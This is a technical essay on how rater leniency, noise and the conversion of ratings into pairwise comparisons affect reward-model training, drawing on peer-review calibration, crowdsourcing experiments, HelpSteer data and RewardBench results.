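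The assignment of raters also affects accuracy. Having one person rate both of two responses measures the difference between them more accurately than having two people rate one each, but it measures their average level less accurately. With the variances in the table, using two people instead of one raises the error variance of the difference from 1 to 1.5 and lowers that of the average from 0.5 to 0.375.

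The average rating of a prompt's responses contains much more information about the prompt in some datasets than in others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated the *between-prompt share* of human helpfulness ratings, the fraction of their variation that lies between prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt. It was about a quarter in HelpSteer and close to zero in HelpSteer2. They also split each HelpSteer prompt's four responses into two halves and found a correlation of 0.38 between the halves' average ratings. The standard formula for combining halves, 2 × 0.38 / 1.38, gives the average of all four a reliability of 55% as a guide to how good further responses to that prompt would be. Some of this reliability could come from the rater's leniency if the same person scored all four responses. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between the two responses' ratings was −0.10, so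 one response's rating was no guide to the other's.

HelpSteer2's averages may still be worth keeping because they describe the two responses that the raters scored, even if the differences between prompts are due to chance and would not recur with new responses.

The near-zero share also suggests that there was little rater leniency in HelpSteer2 for conversion to cancel. Raters scored both responses to a prompt, so large leniency offsets would have moved the two ratings up or down together and raised the share. The evidence isn't conclusive, because raters who score two responses in a row might exaggerate the contrast between them, which would lower the share again.

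### Estimating the offsets instead

A developer who knows which rater gave each score can try to estimate the raters' offsets and subtract them, which would keep the prompt levels. The obvious method is to compare each score with the average of the same rater's other scores. If that average is low, the rater is probably severe.

They could also be low because the rater happened to get bad responses. Suppose the developer assigns responses at random and each rater scores k of them. The average of the other k − 1 scores then estimates the offset with an error variance of (V_q + V_ε)/(k − 1), where V_q is the variance of quality. The correction removes the offset but adds this error, so it helps only if

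V_b > (V_q + V_ε)/(k − 1)

NeurIPS 2014 had 1,474 reviewers, who each gave about four scores. With the fitted variances, the correction would have removed an error of 0.24 and added one of 2.55/3, or 0.85. It would have reduced the overall error only if each reviewer had given at least 12 scores.

Experience at another machine-learning conference, ICML 2012, fits this calculation. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) illustrates the trouble with estimating each reviewer's parameters from few scores by quoting the conference's programme chair, John Langford: "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful."

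The correction can still work when each rater gives few scores. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) simulated 100 reviewers who each scored three papers on a scale with their own offset and spacing. Subtracting each reviewer's mean and dividing by the standard deviation reduced the error significantly. This is consistent with the formula, because three scores can be enough if reviewers differ enough from each other. Between four and six scores per rater would be enough with offsets as large as those in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* and noise as large relative to quality as at NeurIPS.

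A more careful method removes only part of the apparent offset. NeurIPS chairs have calibrated scores since at least 2005, and John Platt, the 2006 chair, used a regularised model that pulls the estimated offsets towards zero. Cortes and Lawrence used a Bayesian version that estimates paper quality and reviewer offsets together. Because several reviewers score each paper, these estimates can account for whether a reviewer's papers also got low scores from others. Even without that information, the best simple correction for a NeurIPS reviewer with four scores would subtract only about 27% of the apparent offset.

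Educational testing has a related tool, the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to human and AI raters who scored summaries on several dimensions from 1 to 5. In this model, the probabilities of adjacent scores satisfy

log[P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − t_c

where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of scoring well on that dimension, and t_c the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. A rater who is more severe by one unit has odds of giving the higher score that are 2.7 times lower at every step. The model doesn't assume that the steps are equal, because each has its own t_c. It does assume that all raters in a group share the same steps, so it handles severity but not a rater with unusual spacing. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for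 Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a model of this kind to remove severity from people's ratings of AI outputs.

Developers who employ annotators for long periods can estimate each rater's leniency much more accurately than conference chairs can. With the NeurIPS variances and 300 scores per rater, the error in an estimated offset falls to less than 0.01, so the correction would remove nearly all of the leniency and keep the levels. But the dataset has to record who gave each score, and answers have to be assigned to annotators close to randomly. If one annotator handled all the programming questions and the models answered those badly, the correction would attribute the low scores to the annotator's severity and erase a real difference in quality.

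### Arbitrary scales

These corrections all assume something about how raters distort their scores. Wang and Shah prove that even without such assumptions, scores can be more useful than the ranking they imply, contrary to what they describe as a common belief. Converting scores into comparisons can therefore lose useful information even when raters' scales are completely unknown.

The basic case has two items and two reviewers. Each reviewer scores a different item, assigned at random. Neither reviewer sees both items, so there is no ranking to use, and a method restricted to rankings can only guess which item is better and will be right half the time. The reviewers' scales can be any strictly increasing functions, even ones an adversary chose to cause as much confusion as possible.

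Picking the item with the higher score doesn't reliably beat guessing. If one reviewer's scores are always above the other's, this rule picks whichever item went to the lenient reviewer. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule beats guessing in every case.

A randomised rule does. It uses the difference t between the two scores and any strictly increasing function w(t) whose values are at least 0 and less than 1. The rule picks the item with the higher score with probability (1 + w(t))/2 and the other item otherwise, so it picks the higher-scoring item more often when the scores are further apart.

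Take w(t) = t/(1 + t). Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and a severe reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1.

| Who scores the better item | Its score | Score of the worse item | t | Chance of picking the higher score | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 72% | 72% |
| Severe reviewer | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 64% | 36% |

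The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right about 54% of the time. It works because the scores are further apart when they point to the better item. To see that this is general, call the two scales f and g and the true qualities x₁ > x₂. Both scales are increasing, so f(x₁) + g(x₁) > f(x₂) + g(x₂), which rearranges to

f(x₁) − g(x₂) > f(x₂) − g(x₁)

Each side is the score of the first reviewer's item minus the score of the other item. In the example, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.4. If one reviewer always scores higher, the lead is therefore larger when that reviewer gets the better item. If neither reviewer always scores higher, the better item gets the higher score at least as often as not, and the rule still wins.

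The theorem requires strictly increasing scales and a random assignment that the adversary can't foresee. It still holds with noisy scores, provided the noise in every score is independent and comes from the same distribution. On a scale with few points, items of different quality can get the same score, and the guarantee sometimes weakens from better than guessing to no worse than guessing.

The gain can be arbitrarily small. If each reviewer's scores for the two items differed by 0.02 instead of 0.2, and the lenient reviewer still scored 0.6 above the severe one, the rule would be right only 50.4% of the time. The rule also performs badly when reviewers are good. If both reviewers gave the better item 0.9 and the other 0.7, picking the higher score would always be right, but the rule would be right only 58% of the time. Wang and Shah call for methods that keep the guarantee and do better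 when the scales are well behaved.

Small gains can add up over many raters. Wang and Shah extend the rule to two items with many reviewers. They pair off the reviewers, apply the rule to each pair and take a majority vote. This method always beats guessing, whereas comparing the items' mean or median scores does not always do so. With 101 pairs like the one in the example, the vote would be right about 79% of the time.

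In the extension closest to reward modelling, each reviewer scores two items from a larger set. Comparing the items within each pair leaves the order of some items undetermined. Wang and Shah's method first finds a ranking that agrees with all the comparisons, then uses the scores to order some neighbouring items whose order is undetermined. If every true ranking is equally likely, this recovers the complete ranking more often than any method that uses only the comparisons. Their pairs are drawn at random from the whole set, while reward modelling pairs responses to the same prompt. But converted ratings also leave many orders undetermined, including that of any two responses to different prompts, so the scores could help in the same way.

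This is a weak practical argument for keeping ratings. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) objects that earlier work on arbitrary distortion still relies on worst-case assumptions and on reviewers who each see only two items. A developer with thousands of ratings per annotator can usually learn something about each annotator's scale, and would do much better using that knowledge than using a rule designed for completely unknown scales. The theorem does show that scores can contain information beyond their order even when the scales are unknown.

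### Noise per judgment

Developers who haven't collected data yet can ask people for comparisons directly. A score seems to contain more information, but a comparison may be easier to get right. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) work out which gives better estimates of quality from the same number of judgments.

Suppose there are d items and n judgments. With scores, each item gets n/d of them, and averaging them leaves a squared error of

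V_s · d/n

per item, where V_s is the noise variance of one score. With comparisons, people judge every pair of items equally often, and each judgment is the sign of the true difference in quality plus noise of variance V_c. Shah and colleagues prove that, for a large enough n, the best achievable worst-case error per item lies between

C₁ · V_c · d/n and C₂ · V_c · d/n

where C₁ and C₂ depend on how large the differences in quality can be relative to the noise, but not on d or n. Doubling the number of judgments halves the error of both methods, and doubling the number of items doubles it. If comparisons are better for 100 items, they are also better for 10,000, so the choice depends on the noise in each judgment.

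The theorem gives only a rough idea of how much less noisy comparisons must be than scores to do better. C₂ is at least 80, so the theorem can guarantee that comparisons do better only when their noise variance is less than one eightieth that of scores. C₁ is at most 0.0002, so it can guarantee that scores do better only when comparisons have at least 5,000 times the noise variance. Most real tasks must fall in between. The 2015 paper by Shah and colleagues has the same kind of undecided region and leaves the exact boundary to future work. Their 2014 advice is more useful. They suggested collecting a few judgments of each kind on items whose true values are known and measuring the noise.

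A standard calculation shows that when two items are almost equal, the sign of a noisy difference contains 2/π, or 64%, of the statistical information about the true gap that the numerical difference contains. This share falls to 13% when the true gap is twice the standard deviation of the noise, because the better item then nearly always wins.

This trade-off applies to comparisons that people make directly. A comparison made from two ratings has the noise of both and loses the size of the difference between them. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem that Shah and colleagues discuss, no method can learn more from transformed data than from the original. A method that models the raters correctly can therefore do at least as well with the ratings as with the comparisons made from them.

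Ordinary regression on ratings has no such model, so it treats a rater's leniency as response quality. Conversion can therefore still beat it when offsets are large and the same rater scored both responses. Direct comparisons could do better than either, because people make them afresh and the data-processing inequality doesn't apply to them. In most of Shah and colleagues' tasks, direct comparisons were less noisy than scores converted into comparisons.

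## Experiments that compare converted ratings with direct comparisons

Researchers have tested whether people's ratings imply the same order as their direct comparisons, using photographs, paintings, chatbot answers and translations. The two orders often differ, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how the researchers collected and counted the judgments. If the orders matched, developers could collect ratings and convert them whenever they needed comparisons, without making the comparisons any worse.

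### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

In 2014, Shah and colleagues gave seven tasks to paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They assigned 100 workers to each task and randomly chose whether each worker gave numbers or compared items two at a time. In the distance task, for example, one group estimated the distances between 16 pairs of American cities, while the other saw two pairs at a time and chose the pair that was farther apart. Shah and colleagues converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted a tie as half an error.

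Five tasks had correct answers. The tagline and search-result tasks did not, so for them the table shows how often people disagreed with each other. The times are medians for the whole task.

| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, converted ratings | Time to compare | Time to rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
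| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Converted ratings did worse than direct comparisons in every task. When people judged distances, the converted ratings were barely better than chance, while direct comparisons were right 83% of the time. A rater's tendency to guess high or low can't explain the gap, because both numbers in a pair came from the same person, so converting them into a comparison cancelled that tendency.

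Ties could explain some of the smaller differences. In the age task, if people who gave numbers ordered faces as well as people who compared them directly whenever their two guesses differed, ties in only 11% of the pairs would produce the whole gap between 13% and 17%. That many ties is plausible if people round to the nearest five years. Ties can't explain the difference for distances, since 88% of those pairs would have had to be tied.

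Comparisons saved less time per judgment than per worker. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed six of the seven tasks, and its counts of answers imply that each comparing worker made half as many judgments as each rating worker. With ten photographs, workers made either five choices or ten guesses at age, so a choice between two photographs took about 6 seconds and a guess took 7. For taglines, a comparison took 50 seconds and a rating 34. Comparisons were much quicker per judgment only for distances and spelling mistakes. Ten numbers can also be converted into 45 comparisons, although Shah and colleagues used only five of them.

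### Whether people compare by scoring first

These results are consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits only comparisons computed from the ratings. It would also limit direct comparisons if people made them by giving each item the score they would have written on the form and reporting which was higher. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare this way. For example, someone can see that one face is older than another without estimating either one's age.

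Rastogi and colleagues tested the same idea more formally. For each pair of items, they measured the difference between how often one item beat the other in direct comparisons and in converted ones. They then shuffled the labels "direct" and "converted" many times to see how often chance alone gave a difference as large. With 2,017 direct and 1,671 converted comparisons from the six tasks, the p-value was 0.003, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

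The results for single tasks are harder to interpret. The p-value was 0.001 for ages, 0.08 for taglines, 0.19 for search results, 0.51 for piano notes, 0.66 for spelling and 0.75 for distances. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the formats differ more in subjective tasks. But the test detected a clear difference for ages, where the error rates were only 4 percentage points apart, and did not detect a difference for distances, where they were 29 points apart.

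A likelier reason is how often workers judged the same pair. Sixteen distances can form 120 pairs, so about 400 comparisons would give each pair only three or four. Shah and colleagues mention that the comparisons in the age task didn't connect all the photographs, which suggests that workers saw the same few pairs repeatedly. If so, the test had far more data on each pair there than in the distance task. The combined result is good evidence that the formats differ in at least one task, but the separate p-values don't show which tasks they differ in most.

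### The same experts in both formats

In the Mechanical Turk data, different people gave the ratings and the comparisons. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same people do both in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, scored the 50 paintings in their category from 1 to 5 on five aspects such as composition. They could consult reference paintings for each score level. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed.

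Zhao and colleagues then converted each expert's scores into comparisons of the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of the converted comparisons and 42.4% of the direct ones. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.31 for the converted comparisons and 0.37 for the direct ones.

The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, which suggests large differences in leniency. Conversion would have removed those differences, but not differences in how many points of the scale the experts used. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 81% of cases. If half of those were 1s and half were 5s, about a third of that expert's pairs would be ties, including many pairs on which other experts had a preference.

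The order of the tasks may have favoured comparisons, because the experts already knew the paintings when they compared them. Comparing also took far longer, about 108 hours against 7 for rating. One expert's comparisons took about 7 hours on average and gave a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings took about 1.4 hours in total on average, and their combined ranking correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. These correlations measure stability within each format rather than accuracy, and fewer than 612 pairs might have been enough. Still, a developer with a fixed budget might well get a better ranking by paying for more ratings.

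Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, found a similar gap in agreement when eight people judged image captions. On average, two people agreed on 85% of the comparisons converted from ratings, after ties were dropped, and on 90% of direct comparisons between captions for the same image. Rating and comparing both took about 10 seconds per question. This is weak evidence, since each format had only ten questions and the two formats used different captions.

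### Two results on chatbot answers

Bansal and colleagues had 13 workers rate a chatbot's answers from 1 to 7 and another 13 compare the same answers in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The direct choice differed from the one implied by the ratings in 59.4% of 500 pairs. GPT-3.5 judged 42,000 pairs in both formats and disagreed with itself on 58.0% of them. (The paper's introduction gives these two figures the other way round.)

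Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2-Preference data look much more reassuring. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the raters' stated preference, even though raters still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of tied pairs.

Putting both datasets in the same form makes them easier to compare. Wang and colleagues report how many pairs had equal ratings, how many of those had a preference anyway, and how many pairs had different ratings but no overall preference. These figures are enough to calculate most of the last column.

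| Outcome | Bansal and colleagues, people | Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | HelpSteer2-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie in both formats | 13% | 28% | 15% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 28% | 30% | 12% |
| Tie in the comparison only | 18% | 19% | 7% |
| Same winner in both | 27% | 14% | 66%, together with the row below |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% | included above |

Most of the disagreements in Bansal and colleagues' data are therefore pairs where one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Reversals, where the two formats picked opposite winners, made up 14% of all pairs for people and 9% for GPT-3.5. If the ratings are tied, the conversion usually drops the pair, whereas a reversal puts a wrong label into the reward model's training data.

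Ties explain only part of the disagreement. When both formats gave a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. With ties included, ratings and choices matched on 41% of the human pairs, compared with the 33% expected if the two were unrelated but the overall numbers of ties and wins were the same. For GPT-3.5, they matched on 42%, compared with 38% by chance. In this dataset, the order implied by the ratings was a very poor predictor of which answer would win a direct comparison.

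One reason is that the answers were hard to tell apart. They all came from the same small model, Alpaca-7B, and about 80% of them got a rating above 4. GPT-3.5 rated most answers 5 or 6, so its ratings were bound to produce many ties. For direct comparisons, Bansal and colleagues asked it to make each comparison twice, once in each order, and recorded "equal" if its choice changed. Many of the ties in direct comparisons may therefore reflect sensitivity to the order of the answers rather than a judgment that they were equally good.

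People also disagree with one another, and the same person sometimes changes their answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of AI responses after three days and chose the same response in only 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If individuals change their answers this often on close pairs, separate groups using different formats will disagree a lot even if the format makes no difference.

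HelpSteer2's design removed many of these sources of disagreement. Each annotator saw both responses, rated them, and then stated a preference in the same sitting. Someone who has just rated one response 4 and the other 2 is unlikely to prefer the one rated 2. The two responses also often came from different models, so their quality probably differed more.

Seeing both responses while rating them may matter as much as any other factor. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings for pairs shown side by side. In 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings implied a different order from the ratings given separately. Direct choices disagreed with the separate ratings about as often. People gave numbers in both rating conditions, so asking for numbers can't explain all of the disagreement. However, the separate ratings were not repeated, so there is no way to tell how much of the 58% was noise.

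Wang and colleagues also removed a lot of disagreement before calculating the correlation. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues excluded answers that neither response was valid. They then averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were far apart. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.49 for the raw preferences and 0.84 after this step. It rose to 0.88 after they also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. Discarding annotations that disagree raises agreement in any dataset, so the raw figure is a better measure of how much individual annotators agree.

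Finally, small disagreements affect a correlation less than they affect a count of exact matches, because a correlation depends mostly on the pairs with large differences, where nearly everyone agrees. Bansal and colleagues count a tie in one format and a slight preference in the other as a full disagreement.

The real share of equally rated pairs with a visible difference in quality is probably lower than 45.5%, because annotators who have to choose can agree by chance. If three annotators find two responses equally good and each picks one at random as slightly better, they will all pick the same one 25% of the time, and the average will look like a consistent preference. Chance among three annotators therefore can't account for the whole 45.5%. But with five annotators, at least three of the random picks always agree, so keeping the three most similar answers would produce an apparent preference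 every time.

It is still unclear why people prefer one answer when rating and the other when comparing. Bansal and colleagues suggest in their abstract that people favor dense answers when rating and accurate ones when comparing. But in an example they discuss, the people comparing chose an answer because it was dense, and the people rating marked it down for being dense.

### A minimum gap for translations

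Researchers in machine translation converted ratings on a large scale and took more precautions than most reward-model developers do. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest for programs that score translations automatically, and needs human judgments to test them against. Its raters used to rank up to five translations on one screen. WMT switched to having them score one translation at a time, from 0 to 100, partly because the direct comparisons were biased against translations that often appeared beside very good ones.

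Bojar, Graham and Kamran (2017), in *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task*, needed at least 15 scores per translation for a reliable average, because single scores were too noisy. They didn't have enough scores for translations from English into Czech, German, Finnish, Latvian and Turkish, so they converted the scores into comparisons between translations of the same sentence, using only pairs whose scores differed by more than 25 points. They chose 25 because the rating scale had marks at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and they reasoned that raters might have considered translations within 25 points of each other equally good.

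Requiring a minimum gap between scores reduces the number of wrong labels. Suppose one translation is truly 10 points better than another, and each score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 15 points. Counting every difference gives the wrong winner in 32% of such pairs. Counting only differences above 25 points lowers the error rate to 17% of the remaining pairs, but discards 71% of all pairs.

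In practice, the rule removed between 51% and 60% of the pairs, depending on the language. Czech still had 32,810 of its 67,404 comparisons, because raters had scored about seven translations of each sentence, but Turkish had only 247 left. The rule also makes the test easier, since a program never has to distinguish two translations of similar quality.

A difference of 25 points out of 100 corresponds to one step on a scale from 0 to 4, so WMT's rule would discard both prompt A, with ratings of 4 and 3, and prompt B, with ratings of 1 and 0. The usual conversion for reward models keeps both pairs and treats them as being as certain as a pair rated 4 and 0.

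Bojar and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that direct comparisons would probably give more stable results than converted scores. WMT still collects scores, but raters in the current contest now mark the exact errors in a translation before scoring it from 0 to 100 (WMT, 2026).

### Which losses come from the conversion

Converting ratings into comparisons loses information only if keeping the ratings would have preserved it. In 12% of HelpSteer2-Preference pairs, the two responses had equal ratings but annotators preferred one, so keeping the ratings would not have preserved that preference.

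Shah and colleagues' data allow a similar check on noise. For spelling mistakes, distances and piano notes, they repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the true values from the workers' answers, this time leaving the ratings as numbers. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one, to measure how well each set of estimates ordered the items.

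| Task | Kendall's tau, comparisons | Kendall's tau, ratings | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.358 | 0.350 |
| Distances | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.168 | 0.330 |
| Piano notes | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.444 | 0.508 |

Even without conversion, the ratings gave a worse order than direct comparisons in all three tasks, so most of the error in the order in these tasks seems to come from asking for numbers. The ratings had a smaller squared error for spelling mistakes, but the difference is tiny compared with the variation between draws.

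Before calculating the squared error, however, Shah and colleagues rescaled the true values and both sets of estimates to run from −1 to 1. This removed the level and the overall spread, so the results don't reflect that the ratings also showed roughly how many miles apart two cities were. Converting ratings into comparisons destroys that information, along with the size of each gap. In HelpSteer2, larger gaps between ratings went with stronger preferences. When raters called one response much better, its rating was 3 or 4 points higher in 93% of cases, while slight preferences most often went with a gap of 1.

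Collecting direct comparisons wouldn't recover the absolute level of quality that is lost when ratings are converted. Zhao and colleagues' experts made 45,900 comparisons, always between paintings in the same category, so these can't show whether the landscapes were better than the flower paintings. The 3,750 ratings could show this if the five landscape experts were about as lenient as the five who judged flowers.

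## Training experiments with scores and with comparisons

Ratings and direct comparisons often disagree about a single pair, but a reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so some of the disagreement may average out. Several groups have tested this by training models on both kinds of data. Most measured only within-prompt accuracy, which can show the harm from noisier labels or from not knowing how much better one response is than another, but not the harm from losing the absolute level of the ratings.

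### Regression against Bradley–Terry

In HelpSteer2-Preference (2024), Wang and colleagues ran what they call the first head-to-head test on matched data. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct either on the ratings or on the same raters' direct preferences. They evaluated the resulting models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks, each with a better and a worse response to one prompt. The score is the average accuracy over four categories.

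| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five rated attributes | 92.4 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry weighted by preference strength | 92.7 |
| Weighted Bradley–Terry, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the loss on each pair by m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

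−m log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

This weighting has the same effect as copying strong preferences into the data two or three times. Suppose 60% of comparisons slightly favour concise answers and 40% strongly favour wordy ones. Training with the plain loss gives concise answers the higher score, by log(60/40), or 0.41. If each strong preference counts three times, the totals are 60 for concise answers and 120 for wordy ones, so wordy answers score higher by log 2, or 0.69.

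On a test of this size, each score has a random error of about half a point. The difference between 93.0 and 92.7 is therefore too small to mean anything, and even regression's 1.5-point lead over plain Bradley–Terry is modest. Plain Bradley–Terry was ahead of regression on reasoning (97.9 against 95.8) but behind on safety (90.5 against 94.6). Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as the loss uses the strength of each preference.

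None of these Bradley–Terry models was trained on comparisons converted from ratings. Wang and colleagues tried conversion in early experiments and found the results "comparatively lackluster", though they give no figures. The table therefore shows regression against only the better kind of comparison, so a developer who converts ratings should probably expect less than 91.5.

The last row suggests that ratings and preferences contain complementary information. But starting from a regression model doesn't keep the scores on the raters' scale. After the weighted Bradley–Terry training and a final step that extrapolated the change in the model's weights, scores on RewardBench responses ran from −33.5 to 2.7, while the regression models' scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4.

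The same data gave a very different result in a study of smaller models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 chat models, each with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, in both ways. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of them, and its lead averaged 13 points across all 40.

In Ahrabian and colleagues' results, the gap was widest, at 28 points, for the largest model, Falcon3-10B, and less than 5 points for the three models with about half a billion parameters. This doesn't support their suggestion well that the gap narrows for stronger models and could disappear at 70 billion parameters.

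A likelier explanation is that many of the Bradley–Terry runs failed. On RewardBench's Chat category, Falcon3-10B chose the better response 96% of the time after regression but only 53% after Bradley–Terry training, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The Bradley–Terry models made one pass through 6,766 pairs in batches of 64, or about 106 updates. The regression models made two passes through roughly 20,300 rated responses, or about 630 updates if a batch held 64 responses. The regression models also learned five attributes per response, and Ahrabian and colleagues chose the weights for combining these by their accuracy on held-out preference pairs.

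Longer training seems to help. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with a margin loss for eight passes over HelpSteer2's preferences, and the model scored 80.2. The four Llama 3.1 models of that size in the 2025 study scored between 59 and 69 with the plain loss. The margin could account for some of the gap, although it made no difference at 70 billion parameters.

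Ahrabian and colleagues also report more overfitting and instability with Bradley–Terry training than with regression. Their study is decent evidence that regression is easier to get right on a small dataset, but much weaker evidence about which kind of label contains more information.

### Correct, permuted and missing averages

RewardBench can't detect whether a reward model has learned levels, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed a direct test around the two parts of the regression loss:

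(1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − t)²

As before, eⱼ is the error on response j, ē is the average error and r̄ is the model's average score for the prompt. The first term trains the gaps between responses and the second trains the level. They ran three versions of the training, which they call arms:

- In the correct-mean arm, t is the prompt's own average rating, so this is ordinary regression.
- In the permuted-mean arm, t is the average rating of some other prompt.
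- In the omitted-mean arm, the loss has no second term, so the model learns only from the gaps.

The permuted arm is a useful control because it has the same number of loss terms and the same spread of targets as the correct arm. Any difference between the two must therefore come from matching each prompt with its correct average.

They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. Each arm had five runs, with the same starting weights and data order across arms. They pooled the responses to 1,123 new prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and averaged the human ratings of those responses.

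| Result | 1.7 billion parameters | 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt accuracy, correct means | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Within-prompt accuracy, omitted means | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| Rating lead of correct over omitted means | 0.118 | 0.095 |
| Rating lead of correct over permuted means | 0.111 | 0.122 |

The correct-mean arm selected better responses in every matched run, even though the omitted-mean arm was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt. Choosing between these models by within-prompt accuracy would therefore have meant picking the worse filter.

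The effect is real but not large. On a similar set of HelpSteer prompts, the average rating is 2.83 when 30% of responses are kept at random and 3.73 when the top 30% by human rating are kept. A gain of 0.118 is about 13% of the difference between those averages.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated the test with models trained on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs. At 1.7 billion parameters, models trained with the correct means scored 0.078 points higher than those trained with permuted means, 0.060 higher than those trained without means, and 0.180 higher than those trained with Bradley–Terry. Permuting the means replaced about 30% of the responses kept with the correct means, and the replacements had ratings about a quarter of a point lower.

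Averages helped here even though almost none of the variation in HelpSteer2's ratings lies between prompts, because a pair's average still describes the two responses in it. If the two ratings are uncorrelated and each has variance V, their average and half the gap between them each have variance V/2, so dropping the averages discards half of the variation in the ratings. Training only on gaps leaves out, for example, that both responses to prompt A were rated higher than both responses to prompt B, which could have taught the model something about good responses in general.

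This may be why the correct-mean arm also ordered pairs better in this experiment, with a within-prompt accuracy of 68.1%, against 66.4% for permuted means and 65.0% for omitted means. Better ordering could explain some of its lead in pooled selection, but probably not all of it, because when the task was to pick the best of four responses to one prompt, the lead over permuted means fell from 0.078 to 0.021, which is within the range of chance.

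A developer would often care about the 0.180-point lead over Bradley–Terry, but only 0.060 points of it came from the level (the prompt averages) in this experiment. The omitted-mean arm, which lacks the level as Bradley–Terry does, was 0.120 points ahead of Bradley–Terry. Its advantage came from training on the size of each gap, although the squared-error loss may also have trained better.

The control arms reused settings tuned for the correct-mean arm, which may have favoured that arm. The weights of two of the 1.7-billion-parameter arms from the HelpSteer2 experiment were lost. Retrained versions finished in the same order but agreed with the originals on only 81% to 85% of within-prompt orders. It is also unclear how much a language model benefits from training on better-selected data. A preliminary fine-tuning test detected no difference between training on data filtered by raw scores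 and training on data filtered after subtracting each prompt's typical score.

### Losses for graded preferences

If gap sizes are worth that much, the loss should make good use of them. Margins and weights require the developer to decide in advance how much more "much better" counts than "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues learn this from the data instead. Let s be the difference between two responses' scores, and let seven grades run from "much worse" to "much better". Six thresholds ζ₁ < … < ζ₆ separate the grades, and

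P(grade k or lower) = σ(ζₖ − s)

Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the first response leads by 2. The model predicts "much better" with probability 27%, "better" with 35% and "slightly better" with 20%, leaving 18% for a tie or a preference for the other response. Training adjusts the scores and the thresholds together, so the thresholds needn't be evenly spaced.

This restores the size of the gaps but not the level, because the scores enter the loss only through s.

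Afsharrad and colleagues compared the method with three alternatives: margins, weights, and a technique that turns grades into fixed probabilities. They used three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The version with symmetric thresholds had the best overall score in seven of the 12 combinations, so it is a reasonable default, though not always the best choice.

They also report that, on the RewardBench pairs each model ordered wrongly, the average score gap was 0.50 for the new model and 3.83 for plain Bradley–Terry. The 35% fall in the number of errors is better evidence of improvement, because the scale of Bradley–Terry scores is partly arbitrary. Dividing every score by 10 would shrink these gaps by 90% without correcting any errors. The new method also penalises large thresholds, which discourages large scores.

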